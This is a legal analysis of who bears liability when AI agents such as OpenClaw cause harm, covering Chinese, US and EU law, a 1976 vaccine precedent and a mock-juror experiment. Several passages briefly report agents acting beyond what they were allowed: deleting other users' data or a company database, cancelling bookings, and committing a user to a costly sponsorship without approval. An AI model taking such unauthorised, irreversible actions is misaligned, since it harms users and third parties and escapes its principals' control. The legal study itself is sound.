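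A reasonable compromise would be to treat the framework as a product and the model's conversation as a service. That would place liability without fault on the company that decides which actions need approval. Chinese law does not currently make this distinction, and even if it did, the requirement that a product be made "for sale" would still protect OpenClaw's maintainers. Until a court or the legislature extends product liability to agents, the safer prediction is that liability will require fault.

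### The agent policy of 8 May 2026

Four months before the opinion, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a policy specifically on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the policy as implementation guidelines that promote 19 typical uses.

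The policy defines agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. It treats safety and controllability as a minimum requirement from development to deployment. In Sinocism's translation, the three bodies call for tools to detect, intervene in, block and recover from agents' non-compliant behaviour. For responsibility, the policy's principles rely on existing law, industry self-regulation and "clear bottom lines and red lines".

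It also describes agents as a form of AI "products and services", so it gives little support to either side in the argument over product liability.

The policy is addressed mainly to the officials and industry bodies that will carry it out. It does not bind companies as a statute would, and an injured person cannot sue for a breach of it. It could still affect a lawsuit in two ways. A judge weighing fault under Article 3 of the opinion might treat the ability to block and reverse an agent's actions as part of reasonable care. The policy also supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Such a standard would bind companies once the authorities adopted it, and a product that breached it could be defective under the Product Quality Law.

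### Model developers, framework companies and installers

In the clinic case, the model developer would probably be liable only for fault. If it sold the model for conversation, a general notice that the model makes mistakes might satisfy a court. That notice would be a weaker defence if the developer marketed the model for agents and knew from its own tests that the model sometimes overrode other people's bookings. The patient would have to prove what the developer knew, and the opinion's rule on driving records would not help because it covers only cars.

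If the developer had published the model for download, Article 2 of the opinion would also be relevant. It directs courts to consider the differences between open and closed models, including their wider risks and how much control the developer has. A developer cannot monitor a downloaded model or switch it off, which is a reason for a lighter duty. But the developer gave up that control voluntarily, so a court could reasonably expect more testing before release.

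**The framework company** may be exempt from liability. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) reports that courts may find suppliers of free, open-source code modules not liable if they have publicly explained the modules' functions and safety risks. OpenClaw's maintainers had a good claim to this exemption because they disclosed dangers in their documentation.

The rule appears in the part of the opinion about intellectual property, so a court might not apply it to a patient's illness. It is also unclear how specific the explanation of risks must be, and Fang would like the court to clarify this. Wu would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems even though openness may increase misuse. A company that sold its own version of OpenClaw would not qualify for Wu's exemption and would struggle to meet the opinion's requirement that the code be free.

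**The paid installer** sells a service, so he must do the work with reasonable care and, if he is in business, clearly warn consumers of its dangers. An installer who charged 500 yuan and left an agent open to the internet could be liable to his customer for breach of contract or for fault. He could also be liable to a stranger if it was foreseeable that attackers would use the agent against other people. The warning in the framework's documentation would not help him, because the customer paid him so that she would not have to read it.

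Conventus Law, a legal publisher, warns that an installer who plants a hidden back door may commit the offence of illegally controlling computer systems, for example by controlling at least 20 of them or earning more than 5,000 yuan. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. People who write malicious skills face a similar penalty. These offences do not cover incompetent installers, and most installers could not afford to compensate someone for a serious injury.

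The patient may also be unable to prove which party caused the cancellation. For false personal information generated by AI, Zhu (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, suggests borrowing from Article 1254 of the Civil Code, on objects thrown from buildings. If nobody can identify the person who threw the object, the residents who might have done so must compensate the victim unless they can show that they did not. Zhu would make the AI provider and the user who might have caused the false information share the compensation. Applying this approach to agents would keep the patient from losing her case for lack of a log, but it could also make careful companies pay for harm caused by careless ones.

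### Cloud hosts and the Ultraman case

A cloud host that offers one-click installation of an agent owes different duties to its customers and to strangers. If the agent deletes a retiree's own files, the retiree can complain about the host's service, because the host chose the version and settings and the Consumer Protection Law required it to explain the dangers. A clause in the terms of use would not necessarily protect the host, since Article 506 of the Civil Code invalidates terms that exclude liability for injuring the other party, or for property loss that a company causes deliberately or through gross negligence. Much more depended on the contract under the American terms that PocketOS accepted.

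A stranger would probably rely on the Civil Code's rules for network services:

- **Article 1194** makes users and service providers liable for violating other people's rights through a network.
- **Article 1195** lets the victim notify the provider, which must pass the notice to the user and take necessary measures suited to its type of service. If it is too slow, it is jointly liable with the user for the additional harm.
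- **Article 1196** lets the user respond that there was no violation. The provider must end the measures if the victim does not then complain to the authorities or sue within a reasonable time.
- **Article 1197** makes the provider jointly liable with the user if it knew or should have known of the violation and did not take necessary measures.

These rules suit some agent accidents. If an agent on a rented server floods strangers with messages, the recipients may be able to trace the server to its host without knowing who deployed the agent. Once they notify the host, it must act or risk having to pay damages. But the rules assume that a user violates someone's rights through the network, and a host might argue that a user whose agent misbehaves by accident has done nothing wrong.

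A court may not expect the host to shut down a customer's server as soon as it receives a complaint. In 2019 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court reversed a judgment against Alibaba's cloud business, whose customer had allegedly run a pirated mobile game on a rented server. The court considered shutting down a server or deleting its data too drastic for a company that could not inspect what its customers stored there, and suggested forwarding a valid notice might be enough. A host that only rents out servers can rely on this reasoning, but it applies less clearly to one that supplies and configures the agent, because that host knows much more about what is running.

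The Ultraman case shows when a Chinese court will expect an AI platform to act without a notice. The platform let users create and share LoRA models, small add-ons that adapt an image generator to a particular subject. Some of these models reliably reproduced Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The copyright owner sued for 300,000 yuan. The platform argued that it only hosted what users uploaded and that the rule on notices protected it. In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform had helped its users infringe copyright and awarded 30,000 yuan (about $4,200). An appeal court upheld the judgment in December, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

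The court found that the platform should have known what its users were doing. Its reasons apply only partly to a host that offers OpenClaw:

| What counted against the image platform | A host with one-click OpenClaw |
|---|---|
| It recommended Ultraman models on its home page | Similar, if the host promotes the agent prominently |
| It earned money from memberships and points | Similar, because it sells server time and sometimes model use |
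| Ultraman was famous, so the infringement was obvious | Weaker, because public alerts described general dangers, not a particular violation |
| The add-ons reproduced the character reliably | Weaker, because an agent's accidents are hard to predict |
| It added controls only after the lawsuit began | Depends on the host; Baidu launched a sandboxed version for businesses during the March boom |

The comparison is closer for a marketplace of add-on skills. Like the LoRA models, skills come from outside authors, and a malicious skill can steal passwords every time someone runs it. A marketplace that recommended such a skill could hardly claim it had no reason to check it. Lawyer Ivy Liang reads the Hangzhou chatbot and Ultraman rulings together as a warning that more control and commercial benefit bring a higher duty of care.

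A host's conduct over the installations themselves is hardest to defend when it could have found the danger without reading customers' data. A host can scan its own servers for the open connections that the authorities warned about in March 2026. If it left its own one-click installations exposed after those warnings and attackers used one to harm a stranger, it would struggle to argue that it could not have known.

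## Governments that promote a product: swine flu vaccination in 1976 and the agent subsidies of 2026

When China's national authorities warned the public about OpenClaw in early 2026, several districts were offering money for its use. The clearest precedent for a government that promotes a product is the American swine flu programme of 1976. Congress made the United States the defendant in lawsuits over the vaccine, in place of the manufacturers.

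### How the United States became the defendant

In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed about 500,000 Americans in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford called for the whole population to be vaccinated.

The manufacturers were wary because of *Reyes*, the Texas polio case that Wyeth had lost even though its leaflet contained a warning. Neustadt and Fineberg's *Liability*, a chapter of a 1978 history of the programme, describes the negotiations. Health officials first offered to take over the duty to warn in the purchase contract. The companies wanted more because they also feared the cost of defending baseless suits, but a federal statute barred agencies from making open-ended promises to pay. The companies' insurers worried less about large awards than about the number of claims that 200 million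 doses might produce. They also thought people would be angrier about an injury if a president had urged them to get the injection in an election year. One insurer told the drug company Merck in April that cover was not feasible "at virtually any price". In late June officials learned that no manufacturer would be covered.

Both houses of Congress passed *Public Law 94-380* (1976) on 10 August, before many members of the House had read it. Its main rules were:

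- An injured person could sue only the United States, not the manufacturer, the free clinic or the nurse.
- The United States was liable for their acts on any ground that state law allowed against them, including strict liability.
- The government could recover its costs from any of them that had been negligent.
- Manufacturers could make no profit on the swine flu vaccine.
- Officials had to write a consent form that fully explained the risks and benefits.

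Congress justified this by citing the government's "unique role in the initiation, planning, and administration" of the programme. It also wanted to persuade the companies to take part.

Vaccination began on 1 October, and in less than three months more than 40 million people, about a third of American adults, had the injection. Swine flu did not return, but some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system damages the nerves and can cause paralysis. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* argues that the vaccine's benefit would have outweighed this small risk if the virus had been spreading. Because it was not spreading, officials suspended the programme on 16 December.

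By December 1978 people had filed more than 3,000 claims for about $3.16 billion, according to *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress. The government had paid only 11 of them, a total of $36,600. Payments grew after Joseph Califano, the health secretary, announced in June 1978 that people with Guillain-Barré syndrome would not have to prove negligence, only that the vaccine had caused their illness and what harm they had suffered. The Justice Department accepted that the vaccine was the cause wherever symptoms had begun within ten weeks of the injection. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) puts the total paid by December 1983 at more than $73 million, less than $2 for each person vaccinated. Almost everyone who sued over a different illness lost.

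Califano gave two reasons for the concession. The consent form had not mentioned the risk of developing the syndrome, which was about one in 100,000, and the government had urged millions of people to have the injection. The National Research Council doubted the second reason, since by that logic a manufacturer, which also makes a vaccination campaign possible, would be liable too. But encouragement can still matter because it changes how people read a warning.

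### Three rulings on one consent form

The consent form stated that "the possibility of severe or potentially fatal reactions exists". This sentence appeared under the heading "Special Precautions", next to advice for people with egg allergies or a fever.

Robert Petty of Iowa skimmed the form on 31 October 1976 and had the injection. Eight days later he developed serum sickness, an inflammatory reaction to a foreign protein, which also affected his heart. In the Eighth Circuit's *Petty v. United States* (1984), the government argued that a warning of death covers every lesser harm. The judges rejected this argument because almost any treatment can cause death, and a person may find a remote risk of dying less real than a description of swollen joints and weakness. Experts had testified that officials chose vague wording to keep participation high. The court upheld an award of $212,802.

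The court also considered the publicity campaign when it decided causation. Petty had been healthy, had no doctor advising him and faced a "hard sell", which in the court's view "greatly minimized the impact of the warning". The court therefore presumed that he would have acted on a proper warning, and the government failed to prove otherwise.

*Unthank v. United States* (1984) was a Tenth Circuit case about transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. The judges noted that President Ford had appealed to the country on television, and called it "a travesty" to suggest that people who had hurriedly signed a standard form after such publicity were adequately informed.

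Other judges disagreed. Warren Mills, who was 55, died of a severe allergic reaction within about half an hour of his injection in Louisiana. In *Mills v. United States* (1985), a Fifth Circuit panel, one of whose judges had written the *Reyes* opinion, overturned an award of $270,000. The form had mentioned both allergic and fatal reactions, and Mills would have learned nothing useful from the word "anaphylaxis". The court considered its ruling consistent with the other two, because a warning can be adequate for one illness and inadequate for another. That does not fully explain the difference, since the dissenting judge in *Petty* thought a longer list would have confused people, and most courts that considered the form had accepted it.

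The reasoning in *Petty* is more convincing when applied to AI agents. A user would learn as little from a public notice that agents "carry security risks" as Petty did from the form. The user would learn much more from a warning that an agent may misunderstand a command and delete her email, like the one in the 10 March 2026 notice from China's national computer emergency team.

*Petty* also matters to companies that install agents under a government scheme. Congress had intended the government to take over the duty to warn, but the court held that this did not relieve the manufacturer of its own duty. It found the United States liable for its own negligence and, alternatively, for the manufacturer's strict liability, which the 1976 statute had shifted to the government. No statute shifts the liability of companies that install agents to the government.

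### The ordinary American rule

Governments are normally immune from suit unless they consent. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, the United States consented to be sued for negligent acts by federal employees if a private person would be liable under the law of the state concerned. The Eleventh Circuit explained in *Daniels v. United States*, a 1983 swine flu case, that Congress meant the Act to cover ordinary torts and not to create new ones. The Act does not allow strict liability, and a judge decides cases under it without a jury.

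The Act also has exceptions, two of which would protect most official promotion.

**Discretionary functions.** The government is not liable for choices based on public policy, even bad ones. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court explained where this protection ends. Kevan Berkovitz, a two-month-old baby, had become almost completely paralysed after taking an oral polio vaccine. His family alleged that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required, and that another had approved a batch that did not meet safety standards. The Court asked two questions:

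1. Did the employee have a choice? If a statute, regulation or policy prescribes a specific course of action, the employee has none, and the exception does not apply.
2. If so, was it the kind of choice that involves social, economic or political judgment?

The Court unanimously let the family's suit proceed, because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. A federal appeals court had reached a similar result in the 1970s in *Griffin v. United States*, which also concerned a batch of polio vaccine that did not meet the government's own standards.

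**Misrepresentation.** People cannot sue the United States over false or misleading statements, even careless ones. In 1961 the Supreme Court applied this exception to home buyers who had paid too much because of a careless federal appraisal. It is less clear that the exception covers bodily injury, because the tort of misrepresentation mostly concerns business dealings.

Suppose an American federal agency's website recommended an agent as safe for small businesses, and the agent deleted a reader's accounts. The discretionary function exception would probably bar a claim over the decision to promote AI, because that is a policy choice. The misrepresentation exception would probably bar a claim over the word "safe", because that claim is about a statement. If the agency's own rules required a security test before any endorsement and its staff had skipped it, *Berkovitz* would help the reader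 with the first exception but not the second.

Even the 1976 statute did not remove these protections completely. Congress removed the discretionary-function exception for claims based on the acts of manufacturers and clinics, but kept it for the government's own decisions. When the government invoked the exception in *Petty*, the court replied that it had used the publicity campaign only as evidence, not as a basis for liability.

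The Act covers only the federal government. An American counterpart of Longgang would be a city or county, whose immunity depends on state law.

GAO's *The Swine Flu Program* (1977) urged Congress to settle a national liability policy before starting another vaccination programme. Congress later chose compensation funds. Since 1986 the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has paid for injuries from routine vaccines, partly out of a tax on them, as *Dispelling Vaccine Legal Myths* explains. A second fund covers emergency products such as pandemic vaccines, and ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* reports that injured people apply to it instead of suing manufacturers. This second fund had paid only about $6.5 million by June 2024, according to GAO.

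A government has less reason to promise to pay for harm caused by agents than it had for harm caused by the swine flu vaccine. The vaccine would not have reached the public in 1976 without that promise, whereas cloud hosts competed to install OpenClaw in 2026 without one.

### State liability in the European Union

A member state must compensate people whom it harms by breaking EU law. The Court of Justice established this in *Francovich* (1991), after Italy had failed to adopt a directive that protected workers' wages when their employer became insolvent. In *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996), a French brewer sued Germany for keeping its beer out of the country, and the court set three conditions:

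1. The rule that the state broke was meant to give rights to individuals.
2. The breach was sufficiently serious.
3. The breach directly caused the loss.

Courts judging how serious a breach is consider how clear the rule was, how much discretion it left and whether the state broke it deliberately. According to a summary from the Asser Institute, the United Kingdom escaped liability in a case brought by British Telecommunications because the directive was imprecisely worded and could reasonably be read the way the United Kingdom read it.

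A state that misses a directive's deadline altogether has no such excuse, since the court held later in 1996 that such a breach is always serious enough. An Austrian injured by an agent before Austria adopts the new Product Liability Directive might therefore claim from the state whatever she lost because of the delay. She would have to prove that she would have won under the new rules but could not win under the old ones. She would also be expected to claim from the companies first, because courts can refuse compensation for losses that she could reasonably have avoided.

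The best-known case about an official's public statement concerned a warning about vehicle lifts made by the Italian company AGM-COS.MET. On 17 January 2001 Tarmo Lehtinen, an official at Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, said on television that some of the lifts put the people working under them at immediate risk, according to Agence Europe's *Finland can be held responsible for damages to a company*. The company sued Finland and Lehtinen for lost sales. According to the *Opinion of Advocate General* Juliane Kokott, Finland replied that Lehtinen had deliberately contradicted his ministry's position and that the ministry had made this clear.

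In 2007 the Court of Justice ruled that a state is responsible for such a statement if the audience could reasonably suppose that the official was speaking with the authority of his office. That depends partly on whether he made clear that the view was his own and whether the ministry promptly corrected the impression. The machinery directive forbade states to obstruct the sale of machines that complied with it or that the law presumed to comply. If the statement was attributable to Finland, the breach was serious enough for liability, and Finland could not rely on its official's freedom of expression. A state that thinks certified machinery is dangerous must use the formal procedure for restricting it. National courts may also hold the official personally liable, but EU law does not require it. Bailleux's *Les droits de l'homme face à la libre circulation* places the judgment in a line of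 cases that weigh free movement of goods against fundamental rights.

A manufacturer can therefore rely on a clear EU right when an official warns people away from its certified product, but someone hurt after an official recommended a product has no obvious EU right to invoke, because no general rule of EU law forbids careless promotion. She would have to use national law. In Germany, for example, the state can be liable if an official negligently breaches a duty owed to her, but normally only if she cannot recover from anyone else.

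Software manufacturers may gain a stronger position in such disputes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, forbids member states to obstruct the sale of digital products that meet its requirements. An official who wanted to warn the public about a compliant agent would be wise to describe a specific flaw and the evidence for it, instead of calling the product dangerous on television.

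### State compensation and guidance in China

China's State Compensation Law lets people claim compensation when state bodies or their staff harm them while exercising official powers. It lists qualifying acts that harm the person, such as unlawful detention and violence, and acts that harm property, such as unlawful fines, licence revocations and seizures. Each list ends with a general category of other unlawful acts that cause injury or damage. For property, the law generally compensates only direct losses.

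A recommendation fits badly into this scheme because nobody has to follow it. The Supreme People's Court also bars lawsuits against officials over administrative guidance, meaning advice or encouragement that people are free to ignore. This exclusion should not protect an instruction that officials call advice but enforce with penalties.

The Longgang measures were a draft, so nobody could sue over them. Even a final version would be a policy document, which Chinese courts review only as part of a suit over a specific decision based on it. A company denied a subsidy might bring such a suit, but a person harmed by an agent would have no decision to challenge.

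### A subsidy, an installation service and a recommendation

The districts took several measures with different legal consequences. No court has ruled on any of them, so the comparison below is a prediction.

| What the government does | U.S. federal government | EU member state | Chinese district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidises private installers | Probably immune, because choosing what to fund is a policy decision | Not liable under EU law unless it breaks a rule that protects users | Probably not liable for the installer's mistakes |
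| Installs agents through its own staff | Possibly liable for negligence, especially if staff broke a specific rule | Depends on national law about careless officials | Probably liable for fault, like another installer |
| Recommends agents to the public | Probably immune under both exceptions | Depends on national law | Not open to court review as guidance |

Under the Longgang District government's draft, the subsidised platform would install the agent and would owe customers a warning, since Chinese consumer law also covers free services. The district would be a funder. A close American parallel is *United States v. Orleans* (1976), which concerned a car accident on an outing that a community organisation had arranged. The Supreme Court held that the organisation's complete dependence on federal money did not make it a federal agency, so the United States was not liable.

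A district would be harder to defend if it subsidised an installer after learning that the installer left agents open to the internet. Even then, Chinese law gives an injured person no clear route to a claim, although they might be able to rely on the civil rules on helping others to cause harm.

Qianhai, a development zone in Shenzhen, planned something closer to a government-run service. Its support measures provide for an AI platform that includes OpenClaw deployment, with a free trial of up to three months for one-person companies. If the zone's own staff ran the platform, they would choose the version and settings, as a cloud host does. A Chinese court would probably treat a careless installation as an ordinary civil wrong, because setting up software for a business is not an exercise of official power. If a state-owned company ran the platform instead, the company would normally be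 the defendant.

Futian uses an agent in its own work, so it could face a different kind of claim. If staff wrongly refused a health permit because of the agent's opinion, the applicant could challenge the refusal, which is an official decision and not guidance. She would not need to show that the software was defective or that anybody should have warned her.

Longgang also advertised its support for OpenClaw developers as "zero cost". The phrase described the start-up package and did not promise that the software was safe, so it would be weak evidence of a misleading safety claim. A promotional page could matter more if it told residents that they could safely connect an agent to their bank accounts. The district could still defend the page as guidance, but an installer that repeated the claim to its customers would not have that defense.

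### What a public warning proves about private companies

Official warnings rarely make a government liable, but they help injured people sue companies. A company can hardly argue that a risk was unknowable once a ministry has warned of it publicly. A Chinese judge could also treat the industry ministry's alert of February 2026 as evidence of what reasonable care required. European courts must consider official safety interventions when they decide whether a product is defective.

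The alert proves knowledge only of the dangers it describes. It concerned default or improper settings that exposed users to attack, so it would help a person whose files a hacker stole through an open connection more than one whose securely configured agent misunderstood an instruction. The emergency team's notice of 10 March covered misunderstood instructions, but it came four days after Tencent's installation event.

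The ministry's alert does not replace a host's own warning, since many of the host's customers may never have seen it. But a customer who had read the alert would find it harder to prove causation, because she already knew much of what the host should have told her. Her own carelessness might also reduce her award.

### Whether promotion weakens another authority's warning

In *Petty* and *Unthank*, the same government wrote the warning and ran the campaign, so the judges could easily read the two together. In China, a national ministry issued the alert and a district published the subsidy offer. A lawyer would distinguish the two authorities, but an ordinary resident may see both as "the government". City News Service's *Shenzhen District Proposes Policy to Boost OpenClaw and OPC Development* (2026) reported the district's draft policy and the ministry's alert in one article on 9 March.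 A reader could reasonably have concluded that the risk was manageable, since officials who knew about it were still willing to pay for the software.

No study shows how many people reasoned this way. The effect was probably smallest among companies with security staff, who could follow the ministry's advice about access and passwords, and greatest among people who relied on free installation because they could not configure the software themselves.

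The contrast was sharper because government agencies and state-owned companies had reportedly been warned not to install OpenClaw on work devices, according to China Policy. An injured resident could cite those warnings to show that the authorities thought the software dangerous enough to keep off their own computers. A district could answer that state offices hold secrets that private people do not, and that the public alerts advised safer settings but did not tell people to avoid the software.

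A government can promote a product without undermining the warning about it if it delivers the two together. *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* (Cang, 2026) reports measures ranging from talent to compliance, and the zone proposed exploring an "AI compliance service centre" (China Securities Journal, 2026). A centre that companies may ignore is a modest safeguard. A district could do more by paying only for installations that run in a sandbox, require approval before deleting anything and show the ministry's advice on the screen. Every subsidised installer would then have to pass on the warning. The court in *Davis v. Wyeth*, the Montana polio case, expected Wyeth to demand the same of the people who ran the clinic.

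Without such conditions, a district's promotion may be most useful in court against the installer. *Petty* supports this by analogy, because the judges held nobody liable for the publicity campaign but let it affect what counted as an adequate warning and who had to prove causation. A host that takes part in a subsidised scheme knows that officials have encouraged its customers to come, so it has reason to expect them to take a brief notice less seriously.

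## Dividing one loss: an experiment with mock jurors and a worked example in three laws

Governments that promote AI agents seldom have to pay for the harm the agents cause, so courts usually divide the loss among the companies behind the agent, the person who installed it and the person it hurt. The rules for dividing it differ so much that the same findings about who was careless can let an injured person recover most of her loss or none of it.

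### How American states divide fault

American juries usually express fault in percentages. Suppose an AI agent causes a loss of $100,000, and the jury assigns 20% of the fault to the injured person, 30% to a cloud host and 50% to an installer who has no money. State law then determines how the injured person's 20% affects her recovery and whether the host must also pay the installer's share.

Most states apply one of four rules to her own fault. The table uses the counts in Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026.

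| Rule | Where it applies | Claim if she is 20% at fault | 50% at fault | 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C. | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative negligence | 10 states, including California | $80,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Modified comparative negligence, 50% bar | 10 states, including Georgia | $80,000 | $0 | $0 |
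| Modified comparative negligence, 51% bar | 25 states, including Texas | $80,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

South Dakota, the remaining state, allows a claim only if the injured person's fault was slight. The firm warns that some states use different rules for product liability.

Thresholds are becoming more common. Florida abandoned the pure rule in 2023 and Louisiana in January 2026, and New York adopted a threshold for some road accident claims in May. In The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom described the resulting "knife-edge problem", in which a person who is 50.1% at fault gets nothing while one who is 49.9% at fault may recover a large sum. The problem can be worse when there are many defendants, as there often are with agents. In Minnesota, a person who is 50% at fault gets nothing if several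 defendants share the other half, because the state compares her fault with each defendant's separately.

Under several liability, the host pays only its own $30,000 share, and the injured person loses the installer's $50,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $80,000 from the host, which can then try to recover $50,000 from the installer. Statutes govern such claims between wrongdoers in most states, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018).

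Many states compromise by imposing joint liability only on defendants above a certain share of fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of Texas, where a defendant must bear most of the fault, and Pennsylvania, where the threshold is 60%. South Carolina exempts defendants less than 50% responsible, according to *Joint and Several Liability*, a list of reforms by the American Tort Reform Association, which lobbies for limits on lawsuits. Nevada and Oregon generally apply several liability but keep joint liability for spills of hazardous substances.

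States also disagree about whether a jury may assign fault to someone outside the lawsuit, as Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* explains. This matters when an unknown thief has exploited an agent, because under several liability the injured person will never recover the share of the loss that the jury assigns to the thief.

Colorado has written a rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's earlier AI act from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). When an automated system materially influences an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan, and the person affected sues for unlawful discrimination,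 the court must divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

The act creates no new joint liability. It generally voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a large developer cannot use its contract to pass its share of the liability to a small deployer. Developers must also tell deployers about known risks and when not to use the system. Only the attorney general can enforce this statutory duty to warn. Most people harmed by agents would gain nothing from the act, because it divides fault only in discrimination cases. It also generally excludes routine scheduling, so it probably would not cover the clinic patient.

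### What mock jurors did with the agent's share

An AI system is not a legal person, so a jury cannot assign it any fault. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know where people put the blame when they cannot put it on the system. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, in each of which the victim lost $100,000:

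- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan cloned an influencer's voice with an AI tool and with other software. A scammer used one of the recordings to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition ignored the warning on an AI-generated diet plan and also followed a friend's advice to fast.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system. Its maker trained the system on the file, and the system later reproduced long passages for strangers.
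- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asked an agent to fix his slow website. It deleted data belonging to an electronics shop on the same server, whose owner had ignored two emails recommending backups.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI system, the company that had built and deployed it, and the system itself. They then learned that the system could not bear legal fault and divided the fault again among the other three. Before the last round, two-thirds of them learned a rule with a threshold, such as contributory negligence or joint liability for a party at least 51% at fault, while the rest learned only rules without thresholds. In that round, a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive as participants entered their percentages.

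About a third of the participants (69 of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. This was most common in the manuscript case (40% of answers) and the deleted-data case (37%), where the company had contributed to the harm, and least common in the diet case (10%). The shares varied widely. One participant assigned 65% to the agent that deleted the data and saw no separate reason to blame its maker, while two answers assigned all of the fault to an AI system.

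When participants could no longer blame the system, they often moved part of its share to someone other than its maker. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system, some of that share went to the victim, the user or both. Part of this is arithmetic, because scaling the remaining percentages up to 100 gives everyone a little more. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found extra blame for the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers. One participant in the manuscript case had given the author 10%, the company 40%, the editor 35% and the system 15%. In the next round, the same participant gave the author 25% and the company 30%.

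In the second round, participants assigned much of the fault to victims who had ignored warnings, on average 64% to the man with the kidney condition and 41% to the owner of the electronics shop. In one group that judged the shop's case, the AI company's share was between 25% and 50% in 25 of 46 answers.

Few participants changed their findings in a way that changed the payout. Of 258 answers from people who had learned about a threshold, 10 crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. Overall, learning about a threshold raised the chance of a result favouring the victim by 3.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). The effect was not statistically significant for any single rule.

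A few changes do look deliberate. One participant reduced the shop owner's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to be paid, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the AI company's share from 10% to 51%, the exact figure that made it liable for the whole award, after assuming that it might have promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the case description included no such promise. None of those who explained such a change mentioned the money.

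The experiment was very different from a trial. All the participants had a university degree, and each decided alone after reading a short description, without lawyers. The survey also reminded them of their earlier answers, which may have discouraged them from changing their minds. For contributory negligence, only 23% of answers started close enough to the threshold for a small change to matter. There is some evidence that real juries adjust their findings. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim than juries in states with the pure rule. That comparison cannot prove that the threshold caused the difference.

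The experiment also treated the developer and the deployer as one company, on the assumption that large firms will divide liability between themselves by contract. It therefore provides no evidence about how a jury would divide fault among a model developer, a framework's maintainers and a cloud host.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. A victim could then collect the full award from the company even if the jury had moved blame to a user with no money. But the rule would not help when blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers. A more direct solution would be to count the system's conduct as the company's own, much as courts do with employees. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, the court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45%, which put the employer over the state's 60%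 threshold for joint liability. One participant reasoned the same way without being told to, saying that "its creator should bear the burden" if a machine cannot be accountable.

### Finding fault in the log

Instead of relying on a jury's impression of who was to blame, a court could start with the record of what happened. *Acting with AI* proposes using the agent's log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool calls and approvals. For the particular step that caused the harm, the court would ask four questions:

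1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the harmful step within the permissions the agent had?
4. Was it a high-risk step, such as one that nobody could undo or that affected outsiders, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

If the agent chose an unauthorised way of reaching the user's goal, the user would resemble someone who hires an independent contractor and does not control how the work is done. Fault would then tend to fall on the company that set no limits on the agent. If the agent pursued an aim that nobody gave it, the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect.

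One of the paper's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who wanted a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, his agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The log would link the sponsorship to his goal but would probably contain no approval of the payment. On this approach, the companies behind the agent could be liable if they had set no spending limit or confirmation step, and Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent authority to sign contracts.

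One objection is that the likely defendant often controls the log. *Acting with AI* acknowledges this and proposes that courts hold missing or incomplete records against whoever was responsible for keeping them. This works well against a company, but less well when an agent like OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, because the user may be the one with a reason to delete the log.

A more basic difficulty is that the log begins when the agent starts work. It would show the command that deleted PocketOS's database, but not why Railway had designed tokens with such broad powers or what its staff knew about the danger. The method is therefore better at separating the user's fault from the suppliers' than at dividing fault among the suppliers. Nobody has yet tested the method against actual judgments.

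Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would trace causes further back, using a graph that includes developers, businesses that retrain models, deployers and users. They would also treat an agent's safety features as evidence of how careful the people behind it had been. A jury would still have to assign each party a percentage of responsibility. No-fault compensation, which Haykel (2025) discusses in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, would avoid this step by paying victims without deciding who was to blame, but it could weaken companies' incentive to prevent harm.

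### One invented loss under three laws

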